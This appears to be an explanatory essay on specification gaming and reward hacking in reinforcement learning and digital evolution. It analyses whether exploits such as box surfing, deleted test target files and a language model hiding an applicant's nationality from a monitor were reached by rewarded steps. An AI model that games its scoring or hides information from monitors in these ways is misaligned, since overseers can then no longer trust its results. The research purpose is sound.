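# Multi-step exploits found by reinforcement learning and digital evolution, and whether their paths were rewarded

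## What counts as a multi-step exploit, and what counts as a valley

A multi-step exploit is a way of scoring highly in a training environment by using an unintended flaw, where the exploit raises the score only if a learner combines several separate behaviours or changes. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case, in which two teams of software agents trained against each other in simulated hide-and-seek. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climb from the ramp onto the box, and "surf" the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because an agent could push itself along whether or not it touched the ground, and a box in its grip moved with it.

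If each step raised the seekers' reward before the whole exploit worked, ordinary trial and error explains the result. If nothing raised their reward until the last step was in place, training found the earlier steps without any reward signal to guide it, which would be much more surprising.

### How reward changes a learner

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the current situation. OpenAI's introduction to key concepts, *Part 1*, sets out the usual vocabulary. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An episode is one trial or game from start to finish. The return is the total reward over an episode, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. Typically,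 the training program runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, adds up the rewards, adjusts the parameters to make actions that went with high returns more likely, and repeats the process with the new policy.

Digital evolution produces similar results by breeding. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that it needs replication, variation and selection. A computer copies a data structure that serves as a genome, alters the copy at random, and lets the better performers have more offspring. A fitness function scores the candidates to determine which ones breed. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance covered before a fall, so the controllers that travel farthest become parents of the next generation. Some systems have no explicit fitness function. Their programs compete for memory or processor time, and the ones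 that copy themselves spread.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for Atari games and simulated walking with a method that sits between the two, and its arithmetic makes the role of reward easy to see. The method takes the current parameters θ, makes n randomly altered copies θ + σε₁, …, θ + σεₙ, runs an episode with each, and keeps one number per copy, its return F. It then moves the parameters:

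θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · (F₁ε₁ + … + Fₙεₙ)

Here σ sets the size of the random alterations and α the size of the move. Alterations that led to higher returns move the parameters further in their own direction. Salimans and colleagues test the alterations in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε. If every copy gets the same return F, each pair contributes Fε − Fε = 0, so the returns don't move the parameters. The method can make improvements only if some copies get higher returns than others.

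A search step is a single change to the learner itself, such as a mutation or a policy update. In both fields, "reward" can mean the learner's overall score, whether that is the expected return of a policy or the fitness of an evolved creature or program. An exploit raises that score through a gap in the environment or the scoring rule.

### Causal links, actions and search steps

A "step" in an exploit can be a causal link inside the simulator, an action within one episode, or a change to the learner. Accounts of exploits often use the word without specifying which. An exploit can have many steps in one sense and few in another.

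In one anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collected, a single move set off a long chain of events. Students in a 1997 university class entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an unbounded board. One entry was an evolved neural network that encoded moves in a way that let it name extremely distant squares. When it did, the opposing programs enlarged their internal boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed, and forfeited the match. Evolution had to find only a network that named a faraway square, because the opponents' own software caused everything that followed. The anecdote does not give the number of mutations this took, but the number of causal links is no reason to think it was large.

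In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define multi-step exploits in terms of chains of actions. MONA is a training method meant to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy spread over several steps of an episode earns a high return. At least two of those steps must be "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return. A step ends when the environment responds or gives a reward, so the policy could take the result into account before acting again.

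The test environment Camera Dropbox shows how a sequence of actions can look like a valley without being one. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and every move subtracts 0.01. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can then push both boxes in and earn both points.

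Suppose that honest play takes 10 moves and the exploit takes 25 (the move counts are invented for the example). Honest play returns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, and the exploit returns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. After ten moves, the cheating agent is well behind because it has lost 0.10 to move penalties and has nothing in the hole yet. Its score falls before it rises above the honest agent's, but training compares the returns of whole episodes, and by that measure the exploit is better. The dip occurs within one episode played by one policy, so it doesn't show whether there was a valley on the way to that policy. That depends on what earlier policies earned over their whole episodes.

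Short-sighted training is an exception. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t moves into the episode by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, the exploit's two points, which arrive on moves 20 and 25, count for roughly 0.12 and 0.07 at the outset, while the honest point on move 10 counts for 0.35 (ignoring the small penalty for moving). Honest play therefore has the higher discounted return. Farquhar and colleagues use the same effect deliberately. Their method rewards each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will turn out to be. An agent trained this way did not learn to block the camera, while one trained with a longer horizon did. So an early sacrifice can keep an exploit from being worthwhile, but it does this by lowering the return that training assigns to the finished exploit, which is a separate matter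 from the path by which a learner would reach it.

That path is the search chain, the succession of versions that the learner passes through as mutations or updates accumulate. The kind of valley that matters for the question about box surfing can occur only in this chain, because this is the only place where selection or training favors one version over the next.

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how the action chain and the search chain can differ. A language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality matched the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality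 in the wording of its summary and use it when deciding. This takes two coordinated actions, so it counts as multi-step by their definition. To test how much coordination the exploit needed, they had a frozen model make the decision. They found that training had first reached a cruder exploit, which needed little coordination and was already rewarded, and only later the better, coordinated one. Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss valleys here, but this looks like an exploit with two necessary actions and a rewarded version on the way.

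Long action chains do affect the search when rewards are rare. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that an agent may need a precise sequence of hundreds of actions between one reward and the next. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) rewarded a simulated robot arm only when it put an object on a particular shelf, and a standard learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames of training. The long action chain hindered training because every policy the algorithm tried scored the same, which left training without a direction.

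### Slope, plateau and valley

In a hypothetical arena, a prize sits behind a wall, and a bug lets a robot pass through the wall if it jumps from the top of a crate. The exploit takes three search steps, each of which adds one behavior: pushing the crate to the wall, climbing the crate, and jumping from it. The table gives the total reward for each version of the robot's behavior under three scoring rules, with the prize adjusted so that the full exploit always earns 5.

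| Scoring rule | Start | Pushes crate | Also climbs | Also jumps | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payments for moving the crate and for gaining height | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Slope |
| Prize only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Plateau |
| Prize, less a charge of 1 for moving the crate | 0 | −1 | −1 | 5 | Valley |

On a slope, every search step raises the reward. On a plateau, the intermediate search steps leave the reward unchanged, so a search that keeps only improvements stays where it is, while a search that also keeps ties wanders. A valley has at least one intermediate search step that lowers the reward. Under the last rule, a search that compares the crate-pusher with its predecessor discards the crate-pusher, so it never tries the climb. The crate-pushing and crate-climbing versions are stepping stones, intermediate forms from which a small further change can lead to the exploit.

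The finished robot jumps through the wall in the same way under all three rules, so a video of the jump cannot show which rule produced it, however elaborate the manoeuvre looks.

Evolutionary biologists have long used these distinctions. In the model in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, a population can acquire either a mutation that helps at once or an intermediate mutation with a fitness deficit δ. A further mutation on top of the intermediate produces something fitter than the easy option. The path through the intermediate crosses a valley if δ is above zero and a plateau if δ is zero. The border between plateau and slope is less sharp than the table suggests. In *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, populations cross intermediates with a slight enough advantage as if they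 were neutral. Similarly, a reward sequence of 0, 0.001, 0.002, 5 is formally a slope, but it may work as a plateau in a small or noisy search.

A stricter definition of a valley comes from Edhan and Hellman (2025), in *Game changing mutation*. It starts from two local maxima, g₁ and g₂, which are genotypes that no single mutation improves. They bound a fitness valley if

- g₂ is fitter than g₁;
- at least two mutations separate them (their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ, is two or more);
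- no other local maximum g₃ lies between them, where "between" means that the distance from g₁ to g₃ plus the distance from g₃ to g₂ equals the distance from g₁ to g₂.

The last condition stops a long route with resting places from counting as one wide valley. Their smallest example has two genes with two variants each. (a₁, b₁) has fitness 1, (a₂, b₂) has fitness 2, and both mixed combinations have a low fitness δ. A population at (a₁, b₁) loses fitness if it changes either gene alone but gains fitness if it changes both.

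This definition concerns everything within reach of the starting point, but the record of a training run usually covers only the route the learner took. This matters in Edhan and Hellman's example once they add a third variant, b₃, which gives fitness 3/2 with a₁ and 7/4 with a₂. The path (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₃), (a₂, b₃), (a₂, b₂) then raises fitness at every step, from 1 to 3/2, 7/4 and 2, although a valley still separates the two ends if only the original variants are considered. In their model of a sexually reproducing population, b₃ sets off the move to (a₂, b₂) and then dies out, so someone who saw the population only before and after might not know that b₃ had been involved. Similarly, a learned exploit could develop through a behaviour that was rewarded for a while and then disappeared, and the finished exploit would then seem to have no precursor.

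### Undirected search and planning

Someone who knows about the bug in the arena can write a program that pushes, climbs and jumps all at once, accepting the penalty for moving the crate because the final reward is larger. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky (2007) contrasts natural evolution with a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. People can make coordinated changes to several parts at once, and can design one part now because they plan to design another later. An undirected search can't credit a program that only pushes the crate for a jump that doesn't exist yet.

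Whether a path crosses a valley therefore matters to anyone who relies on an environment or a scoring rule. If long training turns up no exploit, that is decent evidence that no easy path with a reward at each step leads to one. It is much weaker evidence against an exploit across a valley, which an attacker who plans ahead could build from steps that are useless or lower the score on their own. If a search that needs a reward at each step does reach an exploit that seems to lie across a valley, then either there was a rewarded route that nobody noticed or something besides the reward helped the search.

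The claim that a search needs a payoff at each step fits some searches better than others, and even those can sometimes cross a valley. A population at a local maximum can escape if two mutations occur in one individual, though Edhan and Hellman call this extremely rare. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) analyzes DLB, a benchmark problem with fitness valleys. For a broad class of algorithms that keep one current solution, try one variation at a time, and never accept a worse one, the running time grows at least with the cube of the problem's size. The Metropolis algorithm, which sometimes accepts a worse solution, can be significantly faster.

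A search can also be designed to keep versions that earn no reward. Ecoffet and colleagues' method, Go-Explore, stores the different situations it has reached in an archive, returns to one of them, and explores from there. On the shelf task that the standard algorithm had failed to solve, it found successful sequences for all four shelves. The method had two kinds of help beyond the reward. Its designers had specified which situations counted as different, and it could restore the simulator to any saved state.

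Designers can also create a slope by accident. Ecoffet and colleagues note that attempts to reward intermediate progress are a common cause of reward hacking. For example, rewarding a household robot for getting closer to the coffee machine may teach it to knock over furniture on the way. The top row of the table is another example. Someone added small rewards for the crate and for height, perhaps to encourage exploration, and those rewards led the agent through the wall.

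### The evidence that would settle a case

To judge an exploit, one would first want saved versions of the learner from before the exploit appeared. In digital evolution, this means a lineage, the recorded chain of ancestors that leads to the final program or creature. In reinforcement learning, it means copies of the policy saved at intervals during training. The intervals have to be short enough to catch a stepping stone that came and went, as Edhan and Hellman's vanishing b₃ illustrates.

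We also need the reward of each saved version, measured over whole episodes and under the same conditions. In competitive games, the reward curve from training is a poor substitute because the opponents change too. Baker and colleagues caution that discovering a new skill may not change a team's reward. If the hiders improve at the same rate as the seekers, for example, the seekers' reward could stay flat. Testing saved seekers against one fixed set of hiders would show whether the seekers had improved.

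A record of steadily rising rewards doesn't show whether the search needed the intermediate ones. Testing that requires removing them and training again. In the arena, this means deleting the rewards for the crate and for height, keeping the prize, and starting from the same untrained robot. If the trick still appears in repeated runs of the same length, the search didn't need the intermediate rewards, but if it appears only when they are present, the search depended on them. A single failed rerun proves little because chance plays a large part in any such search, and even after many failures, the trick might still appear with more training.

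Few published cases include all of this. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts, most of which describe the finished behaviour but give little or no detail about its ancestors. For these cases, a reader has to infer whether the path was rewarded by working out from the scoring rule what half of the trick would have scored.

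## Counting the steps: evolved creatures, robots and programs

Even without a record of a learner's ancestors, one can estimate how many search steps an exploit took and what each would have scored. The method is to list the parts of the exploit that the learner itself contributes, excluding the simulator's response, and to estimate what a learner with only one of those parts would have scored under the rule in force. Parts that a single mutation could supply together count as one. If that leaves only one part, the path is a single rewarded step, because there was no half-finished version for selection to reject.

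The list of what an exploit requires is easy to get wrong by looking at the finished learner. Lehman and colleagues describe a swimming creature with a small fin on its back that looked carefully placed but wasn't required for swimming. An early ancestor had acquired a large block there by chance. Mutations in that system could never remove a body part, so when the block began to get in the way, selection shrank it to the minimum size and moved it to where it did least harm. Adrian Thompson found the opposite, parts that looked unnecessary but mattered, when he evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. When he switched off elements that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because of some electromagnetic coupling. The safe test is to remove each part and measure the score again. For some exploits,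 nobody can draw up the list, as with a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert whose cause Lehman and colleagues give as unknown.

Whether two parts count as one search step depends on how the genome describes the learner. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains that in an indirect encoding, one piece of genetic information can affect many parts of the body, so a single mutation may lengthen six legs at once. Mating can also join two parts that evolved in separate lines of descent.

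The two counts are far apart in a case from Avida, a platform on which small self-copying programs evolve. Some populations ended up with genomes about twice as long as the ancestral 50 instructions. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a mutation that put a second "copy" instruction into the loop with which a program copies itself. The program then checked for the end of its genome only after every second instruction it copied. If its length was odd, it ran past the end and copied the whole genome again. This added about 50 instructions but took one mutation, or two if we include whichever earlier one made the length odd.

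The number of generations also limits the number of steps. If each offspring differs from its parent by one mutation, a program in the tenth generation has accumulated at most ten mutations, though mating can raise that number. An exploit that appears almost immediately therefore has a short search chain, however complicated it looks.

### Creatures that fell, twitched and flew

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that applied forces at their joints. On land, a creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to keep moving.

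The exploit needs a tall body that holds its shape and tends to topple. A rigid pole of height h that topples about its foot carries its centre of mass sideways by about h/2. Over ten seconds this averages h/20 per second, so a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. A perfectly balanced tower scores nothing at any height, but random assemblies of blocks are seldom balanced, and toppling was probably common from the first generation. After that, every small increase in height raised the score, and mutations in Sims's system mostly made small adjustments to the size of a block. Even a partial somersault adds distance to the fall. Every step of the path therefore seems to have been rewarded, although nobody has published the scores of the intermediate creatures. Sims ended the exploit by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement.

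His swimming creatures evolved to gain energy from errors in the simulated physics. The simulator first used the Euler method, which advances time in small steps and treats forces as constant within each step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors built up during fast movement, and some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

A weight on a spring shows why the error grows with speed. Let the weight have position x, velocity v and angular frequency ω, and let the time step be Δt. The Euler method computes the next position as x + vΔt and the next velocity as v − ω²xΔt. The energy of the weight is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting the new values into that expression multiplies it by

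1 + ω²Δt²

at every time step, although the energy of a real spring would stay the same. With a time step of a hundredth of a second (an invented figure), a weight that swings once a second gains about 0.4% per step, and one that swings five times a second gains about 10%. A creature's limb is not a free spring, but if its errors behave in a similar way, there is no threshold to cross. A slightly faster twitch gives slightly more free energy. The movement also pays before the error matters, because a creature that moves its parts back and forth can already paddle. Again the likely verdict is a slope.

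The jumping creatures are harder to judge. If a creature knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, it triggered an error in the collision code that threw it into the air. This required two parts whose corners could meet and a movement that brought them together correctly, and a near miss gained nothing from the bug. But creatures selected for jumping swing their parts anyway, so their corners may have occasionally met by accident. One of Sims's measures of jumping was the greatest height that a creature's lowest part reached at any moment, so one lucky collision in a trial was enough for a high score. A creature that already jumped a little might have needed only one more mutation. If it first had to acquire a limb that did nothing for ordinary jumping, it crossed a fitness plateau or valley.

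How often an exploit recurs can be evidence in cases like this. During the development of the video game NERO, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them climb vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. Since a search rarely repeats a lucky accident, an exploit that keeps recurring was probably reached by a short or well-rewarded path.

Lehman and colleagues also describe Peter Krčah's attempts to breed jumping creatures. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. This exploit had only one part, the tower's height, and every added centimetre raised the score.

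Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started out lowest, so a motionless tower earned nothing. Some creatures that evolved under this rule were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. They consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the trial, such a creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot high into the air as it turned over.

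This takes a long pole, a heavy top and a kick. A long pole that stands still scores zero, so lengthening the body first gains nothing and may even spoil an ordinary jump. A kick raises the score on almost any body, since ordinary jumping needs one too. Once a creature kicks hard enough to turn over, its foot can rise to about the length of its body, so each added centimetre of pole can add up to a centimetre to the score. The score could therefore have risen step by step if the kick came before the length. In the opposite order, it would have stayed flat or fallen before it rose.

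Krčah's algorithm may have made the order of the steps less important. In *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008), Krčah borrowed three ideas from NEAT, an earlier method for evolving neural networks. He calls the result Hierarchical NEAT in *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013). One of the three ideas is speciation, which protects new variants from immediate competition with better-tuned rivals by sorting the population into groups of similar individuals that compete mainly with one another. If the jumping trials used speciation, a creature with a longer pole and a slightly worse jump could have survived long enough for its descendants to evolve a better kick.

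### Long causal chains and sudden perfect scores

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, and some of the robots crossed the ground by vibrating. Lehman and colleagues explain how this worked. To save computing time, the simulator estimated a robot's stability from its number of cells and used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. In a robot with only a few cells, the lowest cells could sink into the ground between time steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them upward to correct the overlap. These corrections gave the robot free energy, which made it vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

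The robot contributes only a small body to this causal chain, and perhaps a shape that turns the bouncing into forward motion. Other software supplies the rest, as in the tic-tac-toe tournament.

It is less clear whether each reduction in size raised a robot's score. A cell that moves downward at speed v can sink by up to vΔt in one time step, so the free energy should grow with the time step. But a robot that loses cells also loses muscle. At some intermediate size, it might have been too small to crawl well but still too large to gain much from the glitch, which would create a fitness valley. Cheney's robots had a generative (indirect) encoding, so a single mutation may have been able to remove a large part of the body and skip the intermediate sizes. The path remains unknown without the ancestors' scores, though it was probably short. To stop the exploit, the researchers restricted the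 robots by raising their minimum size, and changed the simulator by increasing the damping at ground contact and adjusting the calculation of the time step.

The scoring rule for Robert Feldt's aircraft brake probably had a valley, a range where the score falls before it rises. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good program stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. The evolved programs exploited an error in the force calculation. When a force was too large for the computer to store, the number could roll over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have been catastrophic.

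Whether small improvements could lead the search to the overflow depends on how the rule scored moderately excessive forces. Suppose a simulator stores forces from 0 to 255, turns 256 back into 0, and subtracts one point for each unit of recorded force. A program that brakes with a force of 60 loses 60 points, one that uses 250 loses 250, and one that uses 256 loses none. A search that starts at 60, changes the force by a few units at a time and accepts only improvements will move towards gentler braking and never get near 256. If Feldt's rule penalised stress in the same steady way, every force between sensible braking and the overflow scored worse than either.

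However, Feldt's search did not have to progress gradually through worse and worse landings. He used genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, and one mutation that replaces an addition with a multiplication can change a program's output enormously. Some programs in the random starting population may also have produced huge numbers. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, which left little time for gradual change. Most likely, an early program produced a number extreme enough to skip the worse landings.

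Sudden success is harder to interpret in automated program repair, where an algorithm evolves changes to a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. GenProg, one such system, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another project, the scoring rule limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A single edit could plausibly have produced either exploit, and that edit would have been rewarded immediately.

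In other repair experiments, candidates scored higher the closer their output came to a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave full marks to it and all its peers.

There is no obvious gradient towards this exploit. A program that opens a target file and leaves it intact scores the same as before. Deleting one of several files might have earned partial credit, but that depends on scoring code that Lehman and colleagues do not give. The candidate needed one destructive operation, and several generations leave room for only a few mutations, so the path was probably either a single step or a short plateau. In either case, a graph of the best score would show much the same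 thing, ordinary values followed by a jump.

The deletion also meant that most of the candidates with perfect scores had done nothing to earn them. A researcher who traced the ancestors of one of these candidates would find no sign of the exploit, even with complete records.

### Robot arms with disabled parts

Ecarlat and colleagues searched for a collection of controllers that would make a robot arm move a small box on a table to as many different places as possible. With a working gripper, the search found controllers that grasped the box and launched it into a basket. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm to manage only clumsy pushes. Lehman and colleagues recount that the search found a way to hit the box so that the impact forced the fingers open and left the box firmly gripped between them.

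The search algorithm was Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites, which, like Go-Explore, keeps an archive that can preserve intermediate forms. The user chooses a measure of performance and one or more features in which solutions can differ. For robot bodies, the measure might be speed and the features height and weight. The program divides each feature's range into intervals, which gives a grid of cells such as "tall and light" or "short and heavy". It fills some cells with random solutions and then repeats the following cycle.

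1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of the solution in it.
2. Run the copy, measure its performance, and determine from its features which cell it belongs to.
3. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if its occupant performs worse. Otherwise discard the copy.

Each cell thus holds the best solution found so far with those features. Mouret (2018) calls this solution an elite in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. A new solution competes only with the occupant of its own cell, so it can perform far worse than its parent and still survive if nothing better has been found there. It can then become the parent of a solution in a third cell.

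With the gripper disabled, the finished exploit takes four movements. The arm pushes the box towards its own base, draws the gripper in closer to it, sweeps quickly across the table so that the box forces the fingers apart, and carries the box away. A search that rewarded only lifting the box would give the push a score of zero. But the push moves the box to a new place, so it fills a cell in a collection organised by where the box ends up. A copy that pushes the box and then knocks it back across the table fills another cell. If a sweep happens to wedge the box between the fingers, the arm can carry it to places that no push could reach, and each of those places can fill a new cell.

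Drawing the gripper in is the hardest step to explain. On its own it leaves the box where it was, so it fills no new cell and survives only if it improves performance within the old one. It may have had to appear in the same mutation as the sweep, or as a by-product of some other movement. Apart from this step, the search could plausibly have progressed gradually by filling empty cells.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of help matters. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches devoted to one cell at a time. They attribute such gains partly to "goal switching", in which a solution from one cell is a good starting point for another. *Automatic Acquisition of a Repertoire of Diverse Grasping Trajectories through Behavior Shaping* (2022) describes grasping movements as so rare that a learner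 that depends on exploration has little chance of finding one. A gripper that opens only on impact should make them rarer still. Neither finding shows that the disabled arm needed the archive. Showing that would require a comparison with an ordinary search on the same arm.

Cully and colleagues were similarly surprised by a simulated six-legged robot. They defined the cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait in each cell. They expected the cell for a robot whose feet never touched the ground to stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. A gait that used the feet only slightly would have had its own cell, however slow it was, so stepping stones could have accumulated in nearby cells. The measurement also ignored the first few tenths of a second, so any foot contact while the robot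 turned over did not count.

Moriarty and Miikkulainen had no such archive to explain their 1996 result. They evolved neural networks to guide a simulated robot arm called OSCAR-6 to a target point. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that its main motor no longer worked, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. It slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia swung the whole robot round. It repeated this movement until it reached the target.

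The trick combines a slow wind-up, a fast whip and repetition. If the score depended on the arm's final distance from its target, a lineage that acquired the wind-up first would initially have scored lower than if it had stayed still, because a wind-up without the whip leaves the arm farther away. Whipping the elbow towards the target raises the score on its own if it turns the robot even slightly in the right direction. Adding a wind-up then raises the score further by giving the whip a longer run. Repetition increases the turn further, and it may have needed no mutation of its own. After one small turn, a network that responds to the target's position is in almost the same situation as before, so it may simply produce the same movement again.

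So a slope was available here as well, but the fivefold delay doesn't show whether the search followed it. Both a plateau and a slope with very small gains at each step would slow a search, and turning an arm by inertia yields smaller gains than turning it with a working motor.

### The weakness of the anecdotes as evidence

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the digital evolution community's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes about the work of more than 50 researchers, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. An exploit that grew by small, predictable gains while its designers watched makes a dull story, and people whose searches never found an exploit had none to submit. We therefore can't use the collection to estimate what proportion of exploits in general were rewarded at every step.

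The organisers presented the collection as fact-checked, but some of the events had happened more than twenty years earlier. When an exploit appeared, the researchers usually fixed the bug and went on with the experiment they had planned, and their papers reported the version that finally worked. They had little reason to save the ancestors of a creature that had ruined a run. Ofria's organisms that played dead are a partial exception, because he changed the test several times and saw how they evolved in response.

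Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome predictable once one knows it, and ask for some leniency towards experimenters who failed to foresee an exploit. The same bias affects attempts to reconstruct an exploit's path. Someone who knows how the pole-shaped jumper works can think up a series of rewarded versions that lead to it, and with enough ingenuity could do so for almost any exploit. An inferred slope therefore means that a rewarded route seems to have existed, though the learner may have taken a different one.

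Every verdict in the table is an inference from the scoring rule. The last column adds the reported facts that bear on it.

| Case | Parts the learner supplies | Parts that pay alone | Verdict | Reported or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims: falling and somersaulting | Tall rigid body, toppling | Toppling, then each gain in height | Slope | Inferred |
| Sims: twitching swimmers | Small moving part, high speed | Movement, then each gain in speed | Slope | Inferred; errors at high speed reported |
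| Sims: colliding corners | Two parts that can meet, the right movement | The movement, if it also helps honest jumping | Unknown | Inferred |
| Krčah: pole-shaped jumpers | Long pole, heavy top, kick | Kick, then each gain in length | Slope if the kick came first | Inferred; nearly tenfold score reported |
| Cheney: vibrating soft robots | Few cells, perhaps a suitable shape | Few cells, if few enough | Unknown, probably short | Inferred; mechanism reported |
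| Feldt: aircraft brake | Enormous braking force | Only a force large enough to overflow | Valley, probably jumped in one step | Inferred; almost immediate success reported |
| GenProg: empty list | Early return | Early return | Slope with a single step | Inferred |
| Program repair: deleted target files | Deletion of the files | Deletion | Unknown: a single step or a short plateau | Inferred; sudden perfect scores reported |
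| Ecarlat: disabled gripper | Push, repositioning, fast sweep, carrying | Push and sweep, by filling new cells | Slope, with a possible plateau at the repositioning | Inferred; use of MAP-Elites reported |
| Moriarty and Miikkulainen: elbow whip | Whip, wind-up, repetition | Whip | Slope if the whip came first | Inferred; fivefold delay reported |

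## Estimating how long search takes when no intermediate step pays

Several of these verdicts depend on how far a search can get without a reward. An exploit is unsurprising if the search can reach it by crossing a two-step plateau in a few hundred trials, but it needs another explanation if the only route crosses a valley that takes billions of trials. One can roughly estimate the waiting time from a few facts, mainly how the search makes changes and how many changes the exploit needs, and then compare it with the number of trials the search ran.

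### Three changes among fifty

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm keeps one current version of a genome of n bits. In each trial, it copies that version, flips each bit of the copy with an independent probability of 1/n, and replaces the current version with the copy unless the copy scores lower. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) studies this algorithm because results for it often hold in a similar way for more complicated ones.

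Suppose that an exploit needs k particular bits to flip, and that a change to any other bit lowers the score. The chance that one trial makes exactly the right k flips is

(1/n)^k · (1 − 1/n)^(n−k)

The first factor is the chance that the k bits all flip, and the second is the chance that the rest stay the same. The average waiting time is one divided by the product of the two.

With n = 50 and k = 3, if each flip raises the score and the flips must come in a fixed order, each trial has a chance of (1/50)(49/50)⁴⁹, or about 1 in 135, of making only the next flip needed. All three flips therefore take about 400 trials.

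On a plateau, the program keeps neutral changes, including those that undo earlier progress. If the three flips can come in any order, a third of the possible flips among the three bits undo progress once one bit is right, and two thirds do once two are right. On average, the search makes ten flips among these bits before all three are right at once. One of these flips happens about every 45 trials, so the plateau takes about 450 trials. If the flips have to come in a fixed order and any other order lowers the score, it takes about 810 trials.

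In a valley, the program rejects any copy with only one or two of the flips, so all three must occur in the same copy. The chance of this is (1/50)³(49/50)⁴⁷ per copy, or about 1 in 320,000.

| Path | Average trials for three flips | Average trials for five flips |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, fixed order | 400 | 670 |
| Plateau, any order | 450 | 1,150 |
| Plateau, fixed order | 810 | 2,000 |
| Valley | 320,000 | 780 million |

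The slope and plateau figures assume flips happen one at a time. Allowing double flips shortens the waits slightly, for example from 450 to about 430.

Requiring two more flips adds about 700 trials to the wait on the any-order plateau, but it multiplies the wait at the valley by 2,400. Search can therefore cross a short plateau quickly, while even a short valley takes a long time. Long plateaus are also slow to cross. When twenty bits have to be right at once and can change in any order, the average wait rises to several million trials, because once most of the bits are right, nearly every flip makes a correct bit wrong.

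The estimated time to cross a valley depends heavily on the size of the mutations. Doerr and colleagues show that the usual recommended mutation rate, 1/n for a genome of n bits, works poorly when a search has to jump a valley. In the example with five flips, raising the rate from 1/50 to 5/50 cuts the wait from 780 million trials to about 11 million. They propose drawing a new rate at random for each trial, usually low but occasionally very high. In their experiments with eight required flips, this was at least 2,000 times faster than the usual rate for every genome size they tried, from 20 to 150 bits. An indirect encoding may shorten a valley in a similar way.

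*Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) reports that, on a benchmark valley of this kind, the number of trials needed by two standard families of population-based algorithms grows at least as fast as nᵏ, however many parents and offspring they use.

### Crossing a valley without settling in it

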